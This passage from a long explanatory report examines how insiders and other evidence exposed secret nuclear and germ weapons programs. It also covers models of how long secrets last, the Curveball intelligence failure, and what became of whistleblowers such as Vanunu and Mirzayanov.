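| Taiwan, plutonium (1988) | Attempts to buy a reprocessing plant in the 1970s | American pressure, after an informant left for the United States | Supplied the proof |
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment of uranium (1991) | A defector's tip after the Gulf War | Inspectors' photographs of the equipment | Supplied the lead |
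| South Africa, six bombs (1993) | Satellite photographs of a test site in 1977 | The president's announcement | None known |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant (2002) | Satellite images and purchasing records | An exile group's press conference | Disputed |
| Libya, centrifuges and a weapon design (2003) | Spies in the network that supplied it | Libya's decision to disarm | Came from the supplier's side |
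| Syria, reactor (2007) | Photographs from inside the building | An Israeli air strike | Apparently none by choice |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant (2009) | American intelligence | Iran's letter to the IAEA | Unclear |

Insiders clearly mattered in Taiwan, Iraq and Libya, and they all informed governments in secret rather than going to a newspaper as Vanunu did.

### Leads and proof

Iraq is the clearest case of an insider exposing a secret program. In a 2004 speech posted by the National Security Archive, George Tenet, then CIA director, acknowledged that American intelligence had missed how close Saddam Hussein came to a nuclear weapon in the early 1990s. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi defector told the Americans about calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The United States had used them for its first bombs and then turned to other methods, so few people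 were looking for them. In June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks carrying the equipment away.

Insiders' decisions to talk mattered less in the South African and Syrian cases. A Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, so foreign governments had suspected South Africa for sixteen years before de Klerk confirmed that it had built bombs. Israel obtained photographs from inside Syria's reactor, reportedly by copying them from a Syrian official's computer. If so, the information came from an insider who did not intend to disclose it.

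Taiwan's case is more like Pasechnik's. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, a laboratory that did weapons work under civilian cover. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang became a CIA informant in 1984 and met a case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei. In January 1988 the CIA got him and his family out to the United States. American specialists then dismantled a plant for separating plutonium. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) repeated a report that Washington had learned of the plant from Chang.

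But Washington had suspected Taiwan of wanting a bomb for more than fifteen years. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes an American estimate from November 1972 that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. The next year, American officials learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. They protested in 1976, 1977 and 1978, as embassy reports and visits by American and IAEA inspectors revealed more suspicious activity. Taiwan promised to comply each time, though its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

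Some of that earlier information probably came from insiders too. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book on the case, says that Chang was not an American spy in the 1970s, although many people believe he was, so the United States probably had a different spy then. By the 1980s the CIA was asking Chang to corroborate intelligence it already had, photograph documents and describe new projects. David Albright, who wrote about the program in that book, told Cheung that American officials had not known how to get past Taiwan's cover stories. Chang gave them evidence that Taiwan could not deny.

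### Who discovered Natanz?

At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, described two "top secret" nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, which Iran was building behind front companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, later said that sources inside Iran who opposed the government had revealed its enrichment work. If he was right, Natanz is another case in which insiders exposed a secret program.

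Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, thinks the exiles were repeating secondhand information. He relies mainly on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs, which Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) quotes at length. Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year because of satellite images and purchasing records. About six months before the article, the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates of both sites, and the agency had asked a few of its staff to study them in commercial satellite photographs. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, confirmed the timing in December 2002. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), Lewis's reply to Negroponte, adds that the exiles misidentified Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel.

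Other accounts contradict this version. Reuters reports that the IAEA did not know about the sites when the exiles revealed them. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq* reports that David Kay, who had led the CIA's search for weapons in Iraq, claimed the revelations about Iran and Libya had surprised the CIA. Tenet replied that it was "flat wrong" to say the Iranian exiles had surprised American intelligence.

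Tenet had an obvious motive for saying so. Hibbs's article is better evidence because it appeared more than a year before that quarrel, and the head of an international agency confirmed part of what he reported. The exiles' mistake about the plant's purpose is weaker evidence than Lewis suggests. A builder at Natanz could have known about the excavations and the front company without knowing what the halls were for, just as many Soviet staff did not know the purpose of their research.

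The exiles' source is also unclear. Lewis believes someone leaked the American findings to them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a widespread belief that the exiles got the evidence from Israeli intelligence. Even if they discovered nothing themselves, they made the sites public, and the IAEA then investigated why Iran had not disclosed them.

### Libya's suppliers and Iran's second plant

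Libya bought centrifuge technology from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. Tenet said American and British spies had penetrated the network and that the two countries worked with foreign partners to stop a shipment of centrifuge parts in the autumn of 2003. Libya approached the American and British intelligence services about giving up its weapons programs. By Tenet's account, the Libyans showed their weapon design only after they realized the visitors already knew the nuclear program was for weapons. Iraqi officials had similarly disclosed in 1995 what they thought Kamel would reveal.

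One of the spies was apparently Urs Tinner, a member of Khan's network. Lewis cites Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which says American intelligence recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Lewis thinks this also helps explain how much the Americans knew about Iran. So an insider may have helped find Natanz after all, though he worked for the sellers. Because a human source can supply purchasing records, the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate.

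Iran told the IAEA about its second enrichment plant, Fordow, near Qom, on 21 September 2009. Four days later a senior American official told reporters that Iran had disclosed the plant only because it knew that American intelligence had found it. Common Dreams (2009) disputes the official's claim and argues that American intelligence did not know why Iran had come forward. Neither account establishes whether an insider helped the Americans find the plant.

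### The programs missing from the table

The table would not include a country that built a bomb plant and kept it secret, and there are reasons to think some countries could do this. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could make basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect. According to a description quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for a bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

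A plant that small would be hard to spot by satellite and would have few employees who might defect. If the country made its own parts, there would be no foreign supplier for a spy to join. The programs in the table may therefore be the ones that were easiest to find, because they were large or depended on purchases abroad.

A list of exposed programs also leaves out false alarms. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American estimates of nuclear weapons programs, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. An insider who describes a program that does not exist, as Curveball did, will never appear in the list, so the list makes insiders look more reliable than they are.

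People also remember a defector or a press conference more easily than a customs record. Lewis says American intelligence sources did not want to reveal how they knew about Natanz, so the story that the exiles had found it survived. But agencies have at least as much reason to hide their spies. Tinner's role became public years after his recruitment, and specialists on Taiwan can only infer that the CIA had a source there before Chang. The public record may therefore give famous insiders too much credit and those who stayed secret too little.

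### A model of how long secrets last

Another way to approach the question is to ask how long a secret should last if each person who knows it is very unlikely to talk. Suppose that N people know, and that each has the same small probability p of disclosing it in any given year. The average number of disclosures a year is N × p, so the expected wait for the first one is:

expected wait = 1 / (N × p)

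If 1,000 people know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it each year, the secret will last ten years on average.

The model can also run backward, from a known wait to an estimate of p. Take a program of 30,000 people, roughly the size of Biopreparat, that produces one major disclosure in about 15 years:

p = 1 / (30,000 × 15) ≈ 2.2 in a million per year

This estimate is less precise than it looks because it rests on one event. If disclosures happen independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number in those 15 years runs from 0.025 to 5.6. The chance of seeing one disclosure or none would be about 2.5 percent at the top of that range, as would the chance of seeing at least one at the bottom. The interval puts p between about 0.06 and 12 in a million, so for another program of 30,000 people, the expected wait for a disclosure could be anywhere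 from less than three years to nearly 600.

The choice of N adds a second large uncertainty. Most of the 30,000 might know only their own small task. If just 300 understood what the program was for, the same single disclosure gives:

p = 1 / (300 × 15) ≈ 2.2 in 10,000 per year

Both estimates predict the same 15-year wait for the original program, because the smaller N cancels the larger p, but their predictions for other programs can differ widely. South Africa never had more than 300 people working on its bomb at once. Over 15 years, the lower rate implies about a 1 percent chance that one of them would make a major disclosure, while the higher rate implies about 63 percent. Anyone who applies the model to a new program has to know whether its staff understand as much as the people in the original estimate did.

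The model also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, which is false. Pasechnik ran an institute, knew what it was for and could travel to the West. A junior technician at Obolensk might have known much less and had no chance to leave. Each person's likelihood of talking changes over time too. Alibek reached the United States after the Soviet state had collapsed, when leaving was easier and there was less to be loyal to. One disclosure can make others more likely, by showing that disclosure is possible, or less likely, if the government tightens security.

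### Grimes's three scandals

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from outside the weapons field. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016, *PLOS ONE*) examined whether conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could stay secret, and estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI.

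| Secret | People counted | Years before exposure | Lowest estimate of p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes calculated the chance L that a secret has come out after t years as:

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He assumed that each of the three secrets had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and solved for p. He then used the lowest of the three results for his predictions, which favored the conspirators. Even so, no more than about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent risk of exposure. The limit was about 1,250 people for ten years and 125 for a century. A faked moon landing that involved all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 would have a 95 percent chance of being exposed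 in under four years.

The formula gives odd results for very large groups. Grimes describes φ as the average number of leaks a year, but his expression gives the probability of at least one leak, which can't exceed 1. So in his model no secret can reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than three years, however many people know it. For the moon landing, if φ is replaced with the simpler N × p, the time needed falls from 3.7 years to about 1.8. The difference is much smaller for groups the size of a weapons program.

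Readers found a more serious error within days. Some of the paper's curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure rising and then falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the equation assumed a constant leak rate even when the number of people was shrinking. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation that March in *Correction*. His main conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people.

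The critics' objections to his data are harder to answer. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the PRISM figure of 30,000 covers the NSA's entire workforce, when the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even tens. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same complaint and adds that the three cases are too different to support a general rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals. Both critics also raise the most basic objection, that Grimes used only secrets that came out.

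The size of that last bias depends on how many programs have stayed secret, which nobody knows. Multiplying the people by the years in each of Grimes's cases gives a total of about 350,000 person-years. With three exposures in that time, the rate is 8.6 per million person-years. If the NSA also had just ten other programs like PRISM, each counted as having 30,000 people, and none leaked in six years, they would add 1.8 million person-years and no exposures. The rate would then be 1.4 per million, about a sixth as high.

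Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make p too high, but thought his other choices more than offset this. Counting whole workforces does lower p, but it is less of a mistake than the critics suggest if the prediction also counts whole workforces and about the same share of each workforce knows the secret. Hagen thinks a moon hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. If so, a rate per NASA employee would be useless, and nobody has measured the rate per person who knows. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, defended the paper partly by arguing that three estimates of p were better than none. That may be true, but the highest estimate is sixty times the lowest.

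The Soviet germ weapons program is a useful test of Grimes's estimates because he did not use it to make them. At his lowest estimate of the yearly chance that any one insider exposes a secret, 30,000 people would have about an 18 percent chance of keeping one for 15 years. The chance falls below 2 percent for 65,000 people over 18 years, which were the whole program's final size and the time before its first high-level defector. The second figure is too low, since the program took years to grow to that size. Even so, it suggests that few of the staff knew enough to expose the program, that Soviet citizens were less likely to talk than the Americans in Grimes's cases, or, probably, both.

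The model also assumes that one leak is enough. Hagen objects that leaks and confessions often fail to persuade anyone, and one of Grimes's own cases supports him. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI laboratory from 1992 to 1997, and they ignored him. If only a fraction q of disclosures convince the people who hear them, the expected wait becomes 1 / (N × p × q). This added many years at Dimona, where the 1967 Israeli tip about the separation plant did not settle the matter and Vanunu's photographs appeared nineteen years later.

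## How can an insider's account be checked?

People can check an insider's account by asking whether the insider was in a position to know and by comparing the details with other evidence. They can still get it wrong. In 1967 American officials could not confirm a true report about the plutonium plant at Dimona, and in 2002 American analysts accepted a false one about germ laboratories on trucks in Iraq. The false report came mainly from a source code-named Curveball, and investigators later worked out in unusual detail why so many people had believed him.

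### Why insiders get things wrong

Honest insiders make mistakes because they know only part of a program and fill in the rest with guesses or what colleagues tell them. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) investigated defectors' reports that Saddam Hussein had trained foreign terrorists at a camp called Salman Pak. It learned that ordinary Iraqis all seemed to know about the training, and warned that this made it easy for a source to pass on thirdhand stories. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) describes this episode in a summary of a US Senate report.

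Listeners can also introduce errors. One defector in Orton's summary knew a good deal about Iraqi military buildings but told his interviewers he was unsure which were connected to banned weapons. Analysts' guesses about those buildings then circulated as if they were his own.

Other insiders have reasons to exaggerate or lie. They may need asylum or money, want revenge on a former employer, or hope to bring down a government. They can also tell from the questions what an interviewer would like to hear. But a motive to lie is weak evidence that someone is lying. Pasechnik needed asylum and Vanunu had lost his job at Dimona, yet both gave largely accurate accounts.

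### Curveball's laboratories on wheels

The fullest account of the case is the *Case Study* of Iraq published in March 2005 by the WMD Commission, which President Bush set up to explain the intelligence failure. It does not give Curveball's real name or the country that took him in. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados 2007) identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants.

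In the memo *CURVEBALL Background*, DIA director Jacoby (2005) writes that Curveball claimed to be a project manager who had helped design the plants, and said that Iraq had built seven, three of which had begun production. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), Curveball also gave six locations and named engineers who had worked on the project. He said the project had started in 1995 to evade UN inspectors, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed 12 workers.

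Five German officials later disputed part of this, telling Drogin and Goetz of the *Los Angeles Times* that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. That is hard to reconcile with the story of the accident, and the officials had an interest in blaming Washington. But his meaning may also have changed in translation. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote down his answers in German, and the DIA translated them into English.

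The Germans would not let the Americans question the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, saying that he refused to talk to them. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from him to other American agencies without trying to establish who he was. Its officials later told a presidential commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts should judge whether he was believable. The CIA's weapons analysts compared his story with earlier intelligence and found it plausible, but nobody on the American side was investigating the man himself.

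### The warnings

One American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA checked him for signs of exposure to a germ agent or vaccination against one, which would have supported his story about the accident. The result was inconclusive. The employee also noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had given his lack of English as a reason no American could meet him.

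More seriously, two foreign intelligence services pointed out in 2001 that satellite images of the site where Curveball said the trailers came and went showed a wall across their path. Analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. That year the Germans also reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his information, but that some of his behavior was typical of people who make things up.

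In autumn 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a German intelligence representative over lunch for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the German said Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that Germany would deny all this in public. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wrote in his memoir that the German later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that nobody could verify this single source.

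By then, American agencies had issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgment, which said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The new estimate described Curveball as "credible". The agencies apparently meant that his technical descriptions were plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy.

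CIA officials argued about Curveball at a heated meeting on 19 December. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, pointed out that his information had improved suspiciously over time and then dried up once he had the right to stay in Germany. She said the supporting evidence showed that he had been to the places he described, but not that he knew of any germ work there. The senior analyst on the subject replied that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The official who had called the meeting, an aide to CIA deputy director John McLaughlin, sided with the analyst, regarding her as the expert on the case.

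The aide's memo the next day listed reasons for believing Curveball, including that American contractors had replicated his design and "it works". Leitenberg, the specialist on Soviet germ weapons, looked into this claim. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), a summary of his findings, explains that the contractors had worked from the processes Curveball described. Their work showed that someone could build such a plant, but it was no evidence that Iraq had built one.

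### How the claim reached the United Nations

Secretary of State Colin Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters checking the evidence for his speech to the Security Council and trying to remove anything doubtful. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's office in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information and that he was "problematical". Another CIA official wrote in an e-mail before the war that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*, there is no evidence that anyone gave such a warning.

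Drumheller says he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft of the speech and told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator. By his account, McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." Drumheller says he also mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember the meeting, and Tenet says the call was about a phone number. Prados finds McLaughlin's and Tenet's statements difficult to reconcile with the other evidence. The commission could not determine who was right, but it noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

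On 5 February Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness had described the mobile plants and that other sources had corroborated his account. Powell did not know about the doubts. Three other people had each provided one report supporting Curveball's story. One was an Iraqi major whom the DIA had declared a fabricator nine months before the speech, and another was an asylum seeker who took back his statement in October 2003.

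### How investigators found him out

Soon after the invasion, coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers that the CIA announced were probably mobile germ plants. When shown photographs of them, Curveball picked out parts that he said were like those on the plants he had described. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball's identification was worthless as a check because he was confirming his own story.

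American analysts in Iraq then interviewed the people he had named, which nobody had been able to do from Germany. All of them denied knowing anything about a mobile program, and the supposed designers had never heard of him. His supervisors said they had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the project had begun. His family said he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident, and travel records confirmed it. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA interview him, and he could not explain how the trailers he described could have got past a six-foot wall. The CIA and the DIA withdrew all his reports. The CIA thought he had probably lied to get asylum.

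Investigators could not have interviewed Curveball's supervisors in Baghdad before the war, but analysts had known about the wall since 2001. Iraq had deceived them so thoroughly before 1995 that they read evidence against a weapons program as further deception. The commission blamed poor intelligence work and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the commission had not given readers enough information to rule out excessive White House pressure. Such pressure might help explain why the warnings had no effect in early 2003, but it cannot explain why analysts first believed Curveball, because they raised their estimate of the Iraqi threat in 2000, before Bush took office.

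### The exiles' sources

The major who seemed to confirm Curveball's story came from the Iraqi National Congress, an American-funded group of exiles led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted the United States to help overthrow Saddam. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile germ laboratories. His DIA interviewer thought that much of his information "appeared embellished" and that someone had coached him, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. The major nevertheless passed a polygraph test.

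The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 warning that the major was a fabricator, but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognize which report it applied to. By July they were using his information again. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech without realizing that some of the material under discussion came from the major.

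The idea of mobile laboratories may have started with an UNSCOM inspector rather than with the exiles. In 1998 the inspector, Scott Ritter, told Chalabi that he suspected Iraq had them, since that would explain why inspectors had found so little. Leitenberg's research raises the possibility that Ritter's guess later reached Washington presented as something a defector knew. Nobody has proved this, and the CIA found no sign that the exiles had coached Curveball.

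The group's other sources varied a great deal. One described a new nuclear site, but the CIA and the DIA believe he never visited it, according to Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*. Another claimed to be a nuclear engineer but could not discuss advanced mathematics and described types of reactor that do not exist. When the questions got difficult, he went to the bathroom and came back saying he had remembered something new. The DIA dropped him at once. Orton, who is sympathetic to the exiles, points out that they also gave largely accurate information about Saddam's security services and helped the American military avoid bombing hospitals.

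Khidir Hamza had better credentials than any of these. He had joined Iraq's nuclear program in 1972, and the Middle East Forum's *Saddam's Bombmaker* says that he became its director general in 1987 and fled in August 1994. In 2001, Chalabi took him to meet Paul Wolfowitz, the new US deputy defense secretary. Talking Points Memo's *Remember Khidhir Hamza He* says that Hamza was the main promoter of the theory that Iraq was enriching uranium in very small plants hidden across the country. The Iraq Survey Group found that enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

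David Albright, a former ally of Hamza's who had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, said that Hamza had some good information about the program up to his departure, "but that's it". Times Higher Education reports that Albright also said Hamza's memoir was full of technical errors and exaggerated his importance. By 2001 Hamza had been away for more than six years. His theory was also almost impossible to disprove, because if a search found nothing, he could say that the plants were somewhere else.

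### How much should a second source add?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show what went wrong with Curveball's supporting witnesses. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has mobile germ laboratories. A defector then says that it does. The analyst believes that such a person would say so 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false:

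(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50 percent

In 100 situations like this one, the laboratories would exist in 20, and a defector would report them in 16 of those. A defector would also report them in 16 of the 80 situations where they did not exist, so half of the reports would be true.

Now a second defector, equally reliable and with no connection to the first, says the same thing. The analyst starts from 50 percent:

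(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80 percent

But suppose the second report only repeats what the first defector said. It would then arrive whether or not the laboratories existed, so its probability is 100 percent in both cases:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50 percent

A second report from the same person adds no confirmation. An analyst who mistakenly treated four such reports as independent would reach 98 percent confidence, and Curveball produced almost 100 reports. The commission found that the president's daily intelligence briefing had a similar problem, because frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all had the same source. Newspapers added to this impression. Knight Ridder reporters, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, counted more than 100 articles based on information from Chalabi's group, which was giving the same stories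 to the government.

Analysts can't tell whether two reports are independent unless they know where each came from. Officials told The New York Times (2004) that it had been "standard practice" to leave a source's link to an exile group out of intelligence reports. The CIA then ordered its officers to tell analysts more about sources' identities and possible motives.

The result also depends heavily on how likely the source would be to make the claim if it were false, and motives affect that likelihood. If the hope of asylum made the first defector 60 percent likely to tell the story when it was false, his report would raise the probability only from 20 to 25 percent. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely for a real person, but analysts using the formula still have to estimate how likely he would be to tell the story if it were false. The analysts who believed Curveball mostly asked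 whether his story could be true.

### What made the good accounts checkable

The commission split the job of checking a source between intelligence officers and analysts. Officers should confirm that the source had the access they claim, test their reliability and motives, and make sure no hostile government controls them. Analysts should ask whether the account is consistent, technically plausible and limited to what such a person could know. Curveball's story passed the analysts' tests because he was a trained engineer and could invent a plausible machine.

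The better accounts came with evidence that outsiders could examine, such as Vanunu's photographs. Documents can serve the same purpose, as the papers from Kamel's farm did, but they need checking too. Iraq, for example, had also given inspectors "recreated" records.

Pasechnik named institutes and described the work done in them, so the 1991 visitors could test his claims. Curveball also named places, people and dates, and checks of those details eventually exposed his account as false. An insider who gives many specific details risks being proved wrong, but only if somebody checks the details and accepts the result.

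Accounts are also easier to check when insiders say where their knowledge ends, as Pasechnik did about antibiotic-resistant plague. If insiders are equally certain about everything, including events in other departments or after they left, listeners can't separate observation from rumor.

A claim that something no longer exists is the hardest kind to check. Inspectors who found an empty building in Iraq could not tell whether the government had destroyed its weapons, as Kamel said, or moved them. The CIA accepted that the weapons were gone only after the United States had occupied and searched Iraq. In a 2006 review that Kerr quotes, the agency wrote that eventually "the absence of evidence does indeed become the evidence of absence", because concealment on the necessary scale should have left some trace in the records.

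## What happened to the insiders who spoke, and who tried to protect them?

Pasechnik and Alibek took what they knew to foreign governments that wanted it, then lived safely in those countries. Vanunu went to a newspaper and spent 18 years in prison. Kamel gave up his asylum, went home and died within days. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who wrote about a secret nerve agent in a Moscow newspaper, went to jail twice before prosecutors dropped the case. Since the 1940s a few scientists and lawyers have argued that treaties should protect people like these, or even oblige them to speak, but governments have not agreed.

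| Insider | Apparent motive | Opportunity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | Unease about the purpose of his work | A rare trip abroad in 1989 | Exile in Britain |
| Alibek | Loss of faith in the program's justification | The Soviet collapse | Exile in the United States |
| Vanunu | Opposition to Israel's secret arsenal | Travel abroad after he left Dimona | 18 years in prison, and restrictions ever since |
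| Kamel | A family power struggle | Rank that got him across the border | Death on his return in 1996 |
| Mirzayanov | Anger that the work continued in secret | A newly free Russian press | His job, about 40 days in jail and a 15-month case |

### Why they spoke

Pasechnik left because the purpose of the research troubled him, and a trip in October 1989 gave him the chance. By his account, he did not yet know about the treaty that his institute was breaking. The British government protected him, and he worked as a microbiologist in England until he died of a stroke in 2001.

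Alibek had believed that the Americans were making germ weapons too. He wrote in his memoir that touring American sites with a Soviet team in December 1991 convinced him they were not. By the time he reached the United States, the Soviet Union, whose secrets he was telling, had been gone for most of a year. He went on to work in American biodefense.

Vanunu said he spoke out because he wanted the Israeli public and the rest of the world to know about the nuclear danger, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) report in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* that he argued at his trial that Israel had to acknowledge the program and open it to inspection before it could disarm. He may also have had a grievance. Hall (2026), in *40 years later*, an article for an anti-nuclear physicians' group, writes that Dimona laid him off early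 in 1985, that his union got him his job back, and that he took the photographs after that. Neither motive affects whether the photographs were genuine.

Kamel's reasons for defecting were the least public-spirited. *Turmoil in Iraq* (Baram, 1995), written while he was still in Jordan, lists five and puts family rivalry first. Kamel was competing for money and power with Saddam's son Uday, who had begun to take over Kamel's responsibility for weapons repair. Saddam had also dismissed two relatives from the interior and defense ministries that year, probably without warning, and Kamel might have expected to be next. Baram takes seriously Kamel's claim that he objected to Saddam's refusal to cooperate fully with the UN, but points out that it was also convenient to tell Western governments this.

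*Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service on the Defection* (1995) gives a similar view of Kamel's position. It states that Saddam had ordered a financial audit of the industries Kamel ran, that Kamel had failed to win a leadership post at a party conference, and that a security department had started watching him and his relatives. The service had a strong motive to make a defector look bad, and it also suspected an American and Jordanian plot. But both accounts describe a man who was losing influence at home and had reason to be afraid.

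### Kamel's asylum

Saddam sent Uday and another relative to Amman to ask for the fugitives back. King Hussein of Jordan refused in a meeting that lasted ten minutes. At first he let Kamel call for a change of government in Baghdad, but many Jordanians objected strongly, and officials soon implied that Kamel would have to stop. The main Iraqi exile groups didn't want to work with a man who had effectively been Saddam's deputy.

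In Iraq, Kamel's uncle Ali Hasan al-Majid announced on television that the family had unanimously agreed to permit the spilling of Kamel's blood "with impunity". Baram explains this as a tribal declaration that nobody would avenge Kamel, so anyone was free to kill him. Jordan protected him for six months but offered him few prospects. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Baghdad, where members of his own clan killed him within days.

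### Vanunu's punishment

The *Sunday Times* could check Vanunu's story but not protect him. A woman posing as an American tourist named Cindy persuaded him to go with her from London to Rome. On 30 September 1986, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, drugged him there and put him on a cargo ship. He was still at sea when the newspaper published his information. Israel at first denied to the British government that it had him, then admitted it about a month later. By then Vanunu had told the press himself by writing the place, date and time of his abduction on his palm and holding it against the window of the van taking him to court.

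The court tried him in secret. Amnesty International reports that he spent the first eleven and a half years of his sentence in solitary confinement. According to Hall, an Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, ordered the solitary confinement.

Israel released Mordechai Vanunu in April 2004, after he served his full 18-year sentence, and immediately imposed new restrictions. He could not leave the country, speak to foreigners without permission, or go within 500 meters of an airport or border crossing. The orders were supposed to last one year, but the government kept renewing them. In 2010 he went back to prison for three months for contact with foreigners. Norway, Sweden and Ireland turned down his requests for asylum because he had to apply from within their territory, and he was not allowed to leave Israel.

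Vanunu married a Norwegian professor in 2015 and applied to join her in Norway. Israel's Supreme Court rejected his appeal against the restrictions in December 2019, finding it close to certain that he would publish secret information if the government lifted them. His information was by then more than thirty years old and had been public for most of that time, so it is hard to see what he could have added. He announced in July 2024 that Israel had renewed all the restrictions for another year. Hall wrote in September 2026 that Vanunu was still not allowed to leave Israel or speak to foreigners.

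### Mirzayanov and the secret that did not exist

Mirzayanov worked at Moscow's secret institute for chemical weapons research, where he had run the department that guarded against foreign spies. He knew that chemists there had developed Novichok, a family of nerve agents. One version was a binary weapon, made from two chemicals that form the poison only when they mix. *Novichok on Trial* (Wise, 1994) reports that it was eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal. This work went on while the Kremlin was assuring the United States and others that it had stopped producing such weapons.

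The Los Angeles Times (1992) reports that Mirzayanov lost his job in February 1992 after speaking out against the program. He then published an article in a Moscow newspaper with another chemist, Lev Fyodorov. Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* reports that the article warned of poor safety at the institute and large stocks of dangerous chemicals elsewhere in Russia. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992.

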